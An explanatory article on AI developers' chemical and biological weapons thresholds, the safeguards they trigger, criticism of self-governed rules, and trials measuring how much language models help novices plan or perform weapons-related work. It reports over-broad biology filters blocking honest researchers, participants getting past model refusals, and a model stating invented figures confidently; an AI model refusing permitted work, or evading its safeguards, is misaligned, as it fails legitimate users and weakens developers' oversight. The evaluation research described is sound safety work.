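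Known and new weapons need different remedies, as do leaked and inferred personal data. A developer can remove a known method from the training data, but it has no document to remove if the model designs a new weapon.

Anthropic's thresholds no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons, only chemical and biological ones. In 2025, OpenAI moved radiological and nuclear risks to a list of subjects for further research. The most likely reason for these changes is that the materials are hard to get, so better information helps less, a point OpenAI had made about GPT-4.

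### What happens above a threshold

A threshold matters only if crossing it changes what the company does, and Anthropic substantially revised this part of its policy in February 2026. For each threshold, the policy now lists Anthropic's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. The company intends to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone.

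For non-novel weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing safeguards, and expects them to meet the industry standard. That standard calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model's weights.

The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is wider for novel weapons. Anthropic plans to apply safeguards at least as strong as the existing ones to a wider range of topics, and to advise governments on detecting and responding to the most likely threats. It recommends that the industry adopt protection that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, probably with security close to level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. A model could therefore cross the more dangerous threshold without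 Anthropic being committed to the security it thinks the industry needs.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time on 22 May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people who have basic technical training. It could still rule out that the model had crossed the higher threshold, which concerns state weapons programmes, so it applied nothing stronger.

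The safeguards included classifiers trained to block help with CBRN weapons, as well as tighter security around the model's weights. For example, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights, so that copying such a large file would take a thief long enough for staff to have a chance to notice.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and use software to complete tasks. In June, OpenAI had predicted that its upcoming models would reach the High level in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT Agent as High. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it could not rule this out. OpenAI trained the system to refuse dangerous requests, used other programs to monitor its conversations, and could ban users who broke the rules.

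Both ratings show only that the companies' tests could no longer rule out that the models could teach a novice to make a weapon. They don't establish that the models could do it. Trials comparing people with and without a model might reduce the uncertainty, but they take months, and each company wanted to release its product. Acting as if the threshold had been crossed let the companies release their models at once.

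A mistaken "High" rating does much less harm than a mistaken clearance, but it still does some, because filters meant to catch weapons work also block honest biologists. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic changed the model's biology safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer requests. The company wanted to reduce false alarms, and it kept the blocks on work with both peaceful and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic considered most of the earlier blocks unnecessary.

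Activating a safeguard also does not guarantee that it runs everywhere. Anthropic's threshold worked as intended, but its biological classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026, 11 months after the company introduced the classifiers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) states that the gap affected 133 million exchanges. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, so the danger was probably lower than it would have been for the same number of exchanges with the public.

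### Ratings in 2026

Anthropic has since concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met the lower threshold, for non-novel weapons, but not the one for novel weapons, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*, and it introduced protective measures for both. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Fable 5.1 did not meet the threshold for novel weapons, and it kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

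Uncertainty had different effects at the two thresholds. Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4 were enough for it to activate the safeguards for the lower threshold. It also had doubts about whether Fable 5.1 had crossed the higher threshold, but judged that it had not. The practical difference was smaller than it might seem, because Anthropic's plan for the higher threshold is largely to apply the existing safeguards more widely.

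MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that Anthropic's case for that judgement depended mostly on red teaming by experts and non-experts. The model had failed to give them good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or technical guidance with the right degree of confidence. Testing for these abilities is sensible when the threshold concerns replacing a rare specialist, but the results are hard for anyone outside the company to check, because another group of experts might have got more out of the same model.

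Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level for its CBRN threshold. The company sets this level below the threshold so that it has time to prepare. After ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI continued to treat new models as High in biology, starting with GPT-5 that same month. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a model that OpenAI tested on drug chemistry and genomics, lists eight biological and chemical tests and includes "trust-based access" among the safeguards.

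In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also announced that it would extend the framework to cover training as well as release. Most of the existing framework dated from December 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

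OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the resulting safeguards in three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed computing environments. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that training takes place without an internet connection and that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI tests whether a model behaves as intended before employees use it, and then monitors it closely. The last stage protects against misuse by the public. The weapons thresholds of 2023 dealt mainly with that stage, because a chatbot that only answers questions can do little harm before people outside the company can use it.

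### Information hazards and privacy

Anthropic's current policy includes the idea of an information hazard but doesn't use the term. The company publishes regular Risk Reports on its models and may remove passages that someone could exploit to cause harm. That is close to Bostrom's definition, but it applies to Anthropic's writing about its models rather than to the models' output.

Privacy appears only as another reason for removing passages from those reports. Anthropic leaves other harms to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. Google DeepMind's 2025 thresholds do not cover privacy either.

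The frameworks leave privacy out largely because they address harm on a much larger scale. OpenAI's 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that reveals a woman's address to a violent former husband may get her killed, but that harm is far below the threshold. Privacy law would still give her rights against the company, but a safety framework would not protect her. By 2026, the two kinds of harm that DeepMind had put under one heading in 2021 came under separate rules and often separate teams.

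### Companies that set their own limits

Critics object that the companies write these thresholds, decide whether their own models have crossed them, and can change them when they become inconvenient. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, with oversight from a board committee. All of these people work for or oversee companies that earn money by releasing models.

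The timing of some revisions strengthens the objection. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threat came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft by one of a few employees. That is a reasonable account of the danger from novices, but because the company relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it, an outsider cannot tell whether it did so because of this argument or because of the deadline.

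The February 2026 rewrite went further by dropping the promise to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on every developer. If four companies block weapons requests and a fifth does not, an attacker will use the fifth. A careful company that stopped development would also lose its influence and its ability to do safety research, while the least careful companies set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

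This defence has the same structure as the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious member of a group decides for everyone. One company's restraint probably does achieve little if equally capable models are available without safeguards. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody holds back. When Anthropic changed the rule, it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors have strong safeguards that it has not matched. That promise covers only models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, not those that cross just a weapons threshold.

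Gentic.news also argues that gaps in the tests favour a verdict of "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. The first uses of the thresholds are evidence against this as a general rule, because Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards without proof that a model had crossed the threshold. The criticism fits the novel-weapons threshold better, because the company must judge whether a model could replace a specialist, and few evaluators are qualified to imitate one.

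The companies reply that thresholds written in 2023 were bound to need correction, and that fixed rules would have preserved early mistakes. Anthropic's record partly supports this. In a review of its first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The change may well produce better tests, but it also makes the rule easier to keep.

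Anthropic has added checks that limit its own discretion. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, and Anthropic publishes each version with a list of changes. If the case for releasing a model depends heavily on what competitors are doing, both the board and the trust must approve the risk assessment. Roughly once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report.

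OpenAI's internal arrangements are also in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denied this, saying the team still existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The public cannot easily check whether the team exists, and it would be harder still to judge whether the company followed the team's advice.

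Defenders of voluntary rules can point to sacrifices companies have made. OpenAI delayed its research over Astra, and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitored. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such examples spread through a "Race to the Top". He writes that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. The spread of capability thresholds to nine companies fits his account, though a company can copy the format of a framework without copying its strictness.

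Amodei does not think it is enough for companies to set an example, and in the same essay he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits. It would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. OpenAI has promised to develop shared standards with other leading developers, "with or without government support". Evaluators with that kind of access could examine the unpublished tests behind a rating, but under a voluntary arrangement the company can still decide what to do about their findings.

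## Experiments that measure biological and chemical uplift

Companies base their ratings of weapons risk partly on trials that compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Volunteers write attack plans for experts to grade, answer hard questions about laboratory work, or carry out harmless procedures that need similar skills. Models have appeared to give anything from no measurable help to a large improvement, depending on the task.

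### Differences, ratios and small samples

Suppose a fraction *p*₁ of people succeed at a task with a model and a fraction *p*₀ succeed with the baseline. Uplift is either the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀.

In an invented trial, 5 of 40 people succeed with a model (12.5%) and 2 of 40 succeed without one (5%). The difference is 7.5 percentage points and the ratio is 2.5. A headline could fairly report that the model made people two and a half times as likely to succeed, although only three more people succeeded. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

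(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀],

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sizes of the two groups. Here it runs from about −5 to +20 points. The model might slightly hinder people, or it might rescue one in five of them from failure, so the trial settles very little. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 4 to 11 points.

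A ratio also doesn't show how common success is. The ratio is 2.5 whether a model raises success from 5% to 12.5% or from 0.02% to 0.05%. Among 1,000 people who try, the first change adds 75 successes and the second adds less than one.

### Written attack plans

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reported one of the first controlled comparisons of attack planning with and without a chatbot. Fifteen teams played attackers planning a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. The two groups' plans differed little in viability. If the chatbots had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large 64% of the time. RAND, which published the study, concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

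With 15 teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The teams also used ordinary chatbots with their safeguards on and had some trouble with refusals. The result therefore can't show whether the models lacked useful information or had a good deal of it that the safeguards blocked.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a larger trial, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI assigned them at random to use either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive. Because OpenAI had measured several outcomes, there was a greater chance that one would look impressive by luck. After it corrected for this, the gains were no longer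 statistically significant.

Walsh (2024) argued that both studies were so seriously limited that people should use them to design better research rather than treat them as definitive. That was sound advice, both for people who cite the studies as evidence of uplift and for people who cite them as evidence against it, because a trial too small to detect a moderate effect doesn't show that the effect is absent.

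Anthropic's 2025 planning trial for Claude Opus 4 was smaller still, but its result was more worrying. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

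These ratios compare average marks, not success rates. If one group averages 20 marks out of 100 and another averages 50, the ratio is 2.5. But if a single wrong step in an essential part of the plan makes an attack fail, it may be that neither group produced a plan that would work. The marks do show that the model helped people get more of the plan right, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for adopting stricter safeguards.

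The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for six other developers: DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. It presumably left out OpenAI's GPT-4 study because that model was already more than two years old.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Testing a model on a few hundred questions costs much less than recruiting a hundred biologists. The best-known set of questions is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025. Its questions are about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong, and many include images.

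Each question offers between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A random guess succeeds about once in 16 attempts with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. This strict marking helps explain why expert virologists averaged only 22%, even though they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) recounts. Anthropic reported that Claude went from below the expert score to comfortably above it within a year. Progress on this test seems to have slowed. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% or 59% depending on which version of the testing software Anthropic used, and the later Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic. Because the software version changed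 one model's score by three points, differences of two or three points between recent models mean little.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model tested in November, states that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material and measure practical knowledge, not the ability to complete a biological weapon. The test also involves no human user. A high score shows that a model can answer an expert's question, but a novice may not know what to ask.

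### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared how novices performed with and without language models. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biological questions and computer tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with models and without them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them completed one long task, either with models or without. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the hardest tasks.

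On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without a model and 27.7% with one, which was higher than the experts' score. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without a model and 41.3% with one, while experts scored 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with models, at 32.5% against 25.3%.

Zhang and colleagues described novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) divided by *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀), where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the success rates with and without a model. When a model helps, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so novices with models were roughly three and a half times as accurate as the others,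 which is still a large effect. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect.

The best model working alone often did better than a novice with several models. In molecular biology it scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices who could consult it. Some novices presumably rejected correct answers or asked the wrong questions. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, though in a laboratory, deferring to a model could also mean acting on its errors.

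One long virology task showed no uplift (58.2% without a model and 53.4% with one). Everybody received the key scientific paper at the start, so models may help novices mostly by finding the right source, and much less once novices have it. The comparison is a weak test of this idea because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

The study's evidence doesn't fully support its claim about safeguards. Almost 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past refusals, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. But most of the questions resembled ordinary laboratory problems, and the Virology Capabilities Test deliberately excludes openly dangerous ones. A safeguard that allowed these questions might still have blocked a request for a weapon.

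### Novices in a laboratory

At almost the same time, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people do hands-on laboratory work, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

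The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a list of goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each person was in.

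Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The point estimate is slightly worse for people with models, but the interval is also consistent with models more than doubling the success rate.

The groups differed more on individual tasks. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Completion rates were also higher with models at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a typical task was 1.42 times as likely to succeed with a model, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial produced few complete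 successes, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

Before the trial, the team assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Outside experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. All of them overestimated both the novices and the models. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, reasonably concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect, and that models may have helped modestly.

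An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more positive result with far fewer people. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its users' favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies will usually be too small for statistical tests and should concentrate on recording exactly where people succeed and fail.

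### Why the results diverge

The two large studies of novices tested models of about the same age, yet one found a big improvement and the other found hardly any. Part of the gap arises because the first study scored answers to questions and the second scored laboratory procedures, which require many correct actions in a row rather than one correct answer.

Suppose three independent tasks have success rates of 60%, 30% and 30%. The chance of completing all three is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 5.4%. If a model raises the first rate to 70% and doesn't change the others, that chance rises only to 6.3%. A trial with 150 people would almost certainly not detect that increase, even though the model helped with one task. Something like this probably happened in the laboratory trial, where models helped most with growing cells and much less with the later stages.

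The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch. Participants who used them asked for laboratory materials sooner than the other participants but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and supplies, which an expert might have noticed. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in knowledge tests and include the correct technical terms and relevant details. A novice has to recognise that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge the reply.

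Some participants may have used the models badly. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment can be easier to interpret than a beginner's description. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

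The computer-based study is still relevant, because some steps towards a weapon take place at a desk, and a person who plans better may waste less time in the laboratory. But nobody should multiply a score on a knowledge test by the chance of an attack.

### How much skill can words convey?

Many experts on biological weapons have been reassured by the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from practice rather than from reading. On this view, a chatbot can recite a procedure without enabling a beginner to carry it out. MITRE (2024), a US research organisation, argued that a lack of tacit knowledge, materials and equipment would hinder most people who tried to use AI for biotechnology.

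Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey reject much of this argument in *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They say that safety assessments have treated too many skills as impossible to put into words. Scientists have described many of the practical details of building viruses in writing, and people without formal training have sometimes taught themselves difficult and dangerous technical work. They cite the Norwegian terrorist who made explosives for a 2011 attack. They also broke the work of recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA into elements that can be explained in text, and judged that three models from 2024 could guide a user through them accurately.

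Their evidence shows that models can produce the advice, but not that a beginner can act on it, since nobody in their study followed it in a lab. The terrorist also succeeded without a language model. If determined people can already learn such skills from existing sources, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many assume, but a model also helps them less.

The laboratory trial partly supports each side. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, and even more did with a model. Most people in both groups failed to assemble DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials. So the models failed worst at a task where the missing knowledge was fairly explicit. This suggests that better models could remove part of the barrier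 by making fewer mistakes.

But people preferred YouTube to any model, probably because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what a healthy sample looks like. In early tests at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could process images and sound repeatedly instructed volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Later versions may well make fewer such mistakes. The dispute is largely about whether a novice can describe or photograph a failure well enough for a model to diagnose it, which the trials so far have measured only indirectly.

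Both laboratory trials also tested people with little or no laboratory experience, who may not have the most to gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with a little university biology could ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Half of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial came from biological fields. But the trial found no clear sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from the models when growing cells, the only core task the team analysed in this way.

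### Specialists with newer models

Anthropic has tested people with more training, but on a written task. To evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, it gave biologists with doctorates and no weapons experience 16 hours of working time to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked the protocols for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

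The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Protocols written with Mythos Preview were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. But even the best protocol had two critical failures, so nobody produced one that would work. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. Neither the people using Mythos Preview nor the model working alone, which averaged 4.0 over five runs, reached that level.

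The trend across models is less smooth than these two averages suggest. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group had four days to complete the work and the later groups had three, which may explain the difference. Chance may also explain it, since each group had about ten people.

An exercise on crop disease gave the strongest sign that a model can replace specialist knowledge. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled in using language models, and asked each pair to design a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease with Claude Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist outscored all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the pairs finished it in 16 hours. When Anthropic ran a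 similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell their work from the non-specialists'.

Every pair in these exercises had a model, so the exercises compare specialists with generalists and do not measure uplift directly. Graders estimated the number of working days, and no team did the same work unaided to check the estimate. Still, if a generalist with a model can match a specialist with the same model, the specialist's scarce knowledge gives less of an advantage. That matters for Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns whether a model can substitute for a rare expert.

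### Chemical weapons

Most of the evidence is about biology. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of uplift with human participants, and only one, a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, clearly covered chemical weapons. That trial mixed several types of weapon and found no significant uplift. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's assessment of chemical risk relied on two experts who asked the model questions. None of the trials described here tested whether a model helps anyone do chemistry in a laboratory.

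Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran by far the largest trial of attack planning. It used an unreleased model and 527 participants, of whom 137 worked on a chemical scenario and 139 on a biological one. Participants had taken some college-level science but had not finished a science degree. They had a small fictional budget and six hours to write a plan that could harm at least 100 people. One group had the model from the start, and another had only the internet. A third group planned with the internet and returned on a second day to improve their plans with the model. Experts then rated how accurate, complete and likely to succeed the plans were, without knowing which ones involved the model.

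To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the rating scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise a plan. By this rule, the model gave no material uplift for chemical or biological weapons, but it did for radiological ones. Amazon then added safeguards and repeated the tests until the model no longer exceeded the limit.

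The chemical result is not a clear "no". The model did not improve the science in the plans, but people who revised a plan with it improved the practical side, such as the chances of avoiding the police. On average, security experts gave plans written with the model a 17% chance of delivering the weapon, and plans revised with it a 28% chance. The rule discounts help that appears only in revision, but a real attacker could well start with a plan already written.

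The design also makes the revision figures hard to interpret. People who came back on the second day had four more hours to work, but no group had the same extra time without the model, so some of their improvement may have come from a second look at the plan. As in all such exercises, nobody tested whether any plan would work. The chemists gave the same revised plans an 11% chance of delivery, less than half the security experts' estimate.

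Anthropic ran a much smaller chemical trial for Mythos 5, in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. The company reported that the model gave its users significant uplift, and their plans looked plausible on paper. The model also made arithmetic errors and stated invented figures as confidently as real ones. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. Ratings also varied widely among the three chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1. Two rated it as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it Anthropic's lowest score, for information no better than a textbook or a simple web search.

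### How old the evidence is

A trial takes months to plan, run and publish, and by then developers have usually replaced the models in it.

| Trial | What participants did | Models | Age of models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Planned an attack | Chatbots of summer 2023 | More than 3 years |
| OpenAI | Answered questions about biological threats | GPT-4 | 3 years 9 months |
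| Anthropic's *System card* (2025) | Planned how to acquire a weapon | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 18 months |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Worked in a laboratory | o1 | 2 years |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered questions and did computer tasks | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Mostly 18 months or more |
| Hong and colleagues | Worked in a laboratory | Leading models of mid-2025 | At least 15 months |
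| Gupta and colleagues | Planned an attack | An unnamed Amazon model | Not published |
| Anthropic | Wrote a virology protocol | Claude Mythos Preview | More than 6 months |
| Anthropic | Planned a chemical attack | Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 months or less |

The tests of physical skill are therefore some of the oldest evidence about models that people still cite, while the newest evidence comes almost entirely from paper exercises run by a developer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Later models make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people have had more practice using models. Their trial is better evidence about what novices find difficult than about how much a model can help them in December 2026.

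### Marginal risk

Researchers who measure uplift must also decide what to compare a model with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models, whose weights anyone can download, should be judged by their *marginal risk*, meaning how much harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with existing technology, such as search engines and closed models. They said that an analysis should also account for existing defences and how easily society could adapt them. They reviewed the research available at the time and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models, including in biosecurity.

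The argument is right that showing a chatbot will describe a dangerous virus proves little if an encyclopedia describes it too. The classroom exercise at MIT in 2023 had no comparison group, so it could not measure how much chatbots added to other sources. The argument also draws attention to obstacles that no chatbot removes. If a company that sells DNA refuses a suspicious order, even a well-written plan may be worthless.

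One reply is that the lack of evidence in early 2024 was weak reassurance, because hardly anyone had run the trials. Kapoor and colleagues asked for better research and did not claim to have shown that open models were safe. But developers have to decide about release before the evidence arrives, and a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. People who think the possible harm is catastrophic will want proof of safety before release, while those who value open research will want the weights released unless there is proof of danger.

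Comparing models only with each other can also hide the risk they add together. If two developers have equally capable models that each raise a novice's chance of success from 5% to 12.5%, each developer can show that its own model adds no marginal risk while the other is available. Yet together the two models have added 7.5 percentage points. Using a fixed baseline from before either model existed avoids this problem.

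The older baseline, internet access without AI, is becoming harder to reproduce. Hong and colleagues had to block AI companies' websites and search engines' AI summaries to create a group with "only the internet", and four people in that group still reported occasional help from AI. Few people outside an experiment now search the web without AI, but a trial with this baseline still measures how much language models have added in total.

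Uplift is also only one part of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a future laboratory trial found that models made novices five times as successful. That makes sense, because most people do not want to cause an outbreak, and those who do need more than laboratory skill. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together after they learned the results of the completed trial and one another's views, though the size of the effect remained uncertain.

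### The evaluators' own information hazard

Researchers who test models for weapons risk have to think like attackers, and their reports can be useful to attackers. A good threat model identifies which steps are hardest. A malicious reader can use a list of a model's strengths and typical errors to decide when to rely on it and which answers to check. Even a bare announcement that novices can now outperform experts may encourage someone to try.

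Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call their paper a potential attention hazard, citing Bostrom. They published anyway, leaving out operational detail, because they thought that hiding the result would prevent governments and scientists from preparing. Hong and colleagues left the decision to publish to an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the dangers and approved publication. Two of the trial's funders, including an industry body for AI developers, each had a seat on the board. Such a board can catch dangerous passages that the researchers have missed, but the public has to trust it not to remove passages because they are embarrassing.

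Companies publish less of the detail behind their ratings. Anthropic released its August 2026 Risk Report with some passages removed, and its accounts of chemical tests describe the plans only in general terms. Outsiders who can't examine the plans can't tell whether the graders were too strict or too generous. Gupta and colleagues cite STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and note that no single model report satisfied it.

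If test questions are public, participants can look up the answers, as some did in Zhang and colleagues' study, and developers may accidentally train later models on them. Keeping the questions secret, however, stops other researchers from checking whether the official answers are right. These reasons for secrecy apply to tests on any subject, though they are easy to confuse with concerns about weapons.

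Publishing the number of participants, the time they had, the comparison group, the marking rules and the margin of error helps outside scientists a great deal and gives an attacker almost nothing. Publishing a completed attack plan would greatly help an attacker but add almost nothing for scientists. Outsiders could see several of the weaknesses in these trials, such as a control group of three or extra time for people with the model, only because the researchers had published these details of their methods.

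Repeating a trial would be a stronger check than reading about it, but the public cannot use the versions of models that companies test without safeguards. Hong and colleagues were able to run their trial on models from three developers with the safety filters switched off. Their work shows that a company can let outsiders measure uplift, under supervision and with harmless materials, without giving everyone the same access.

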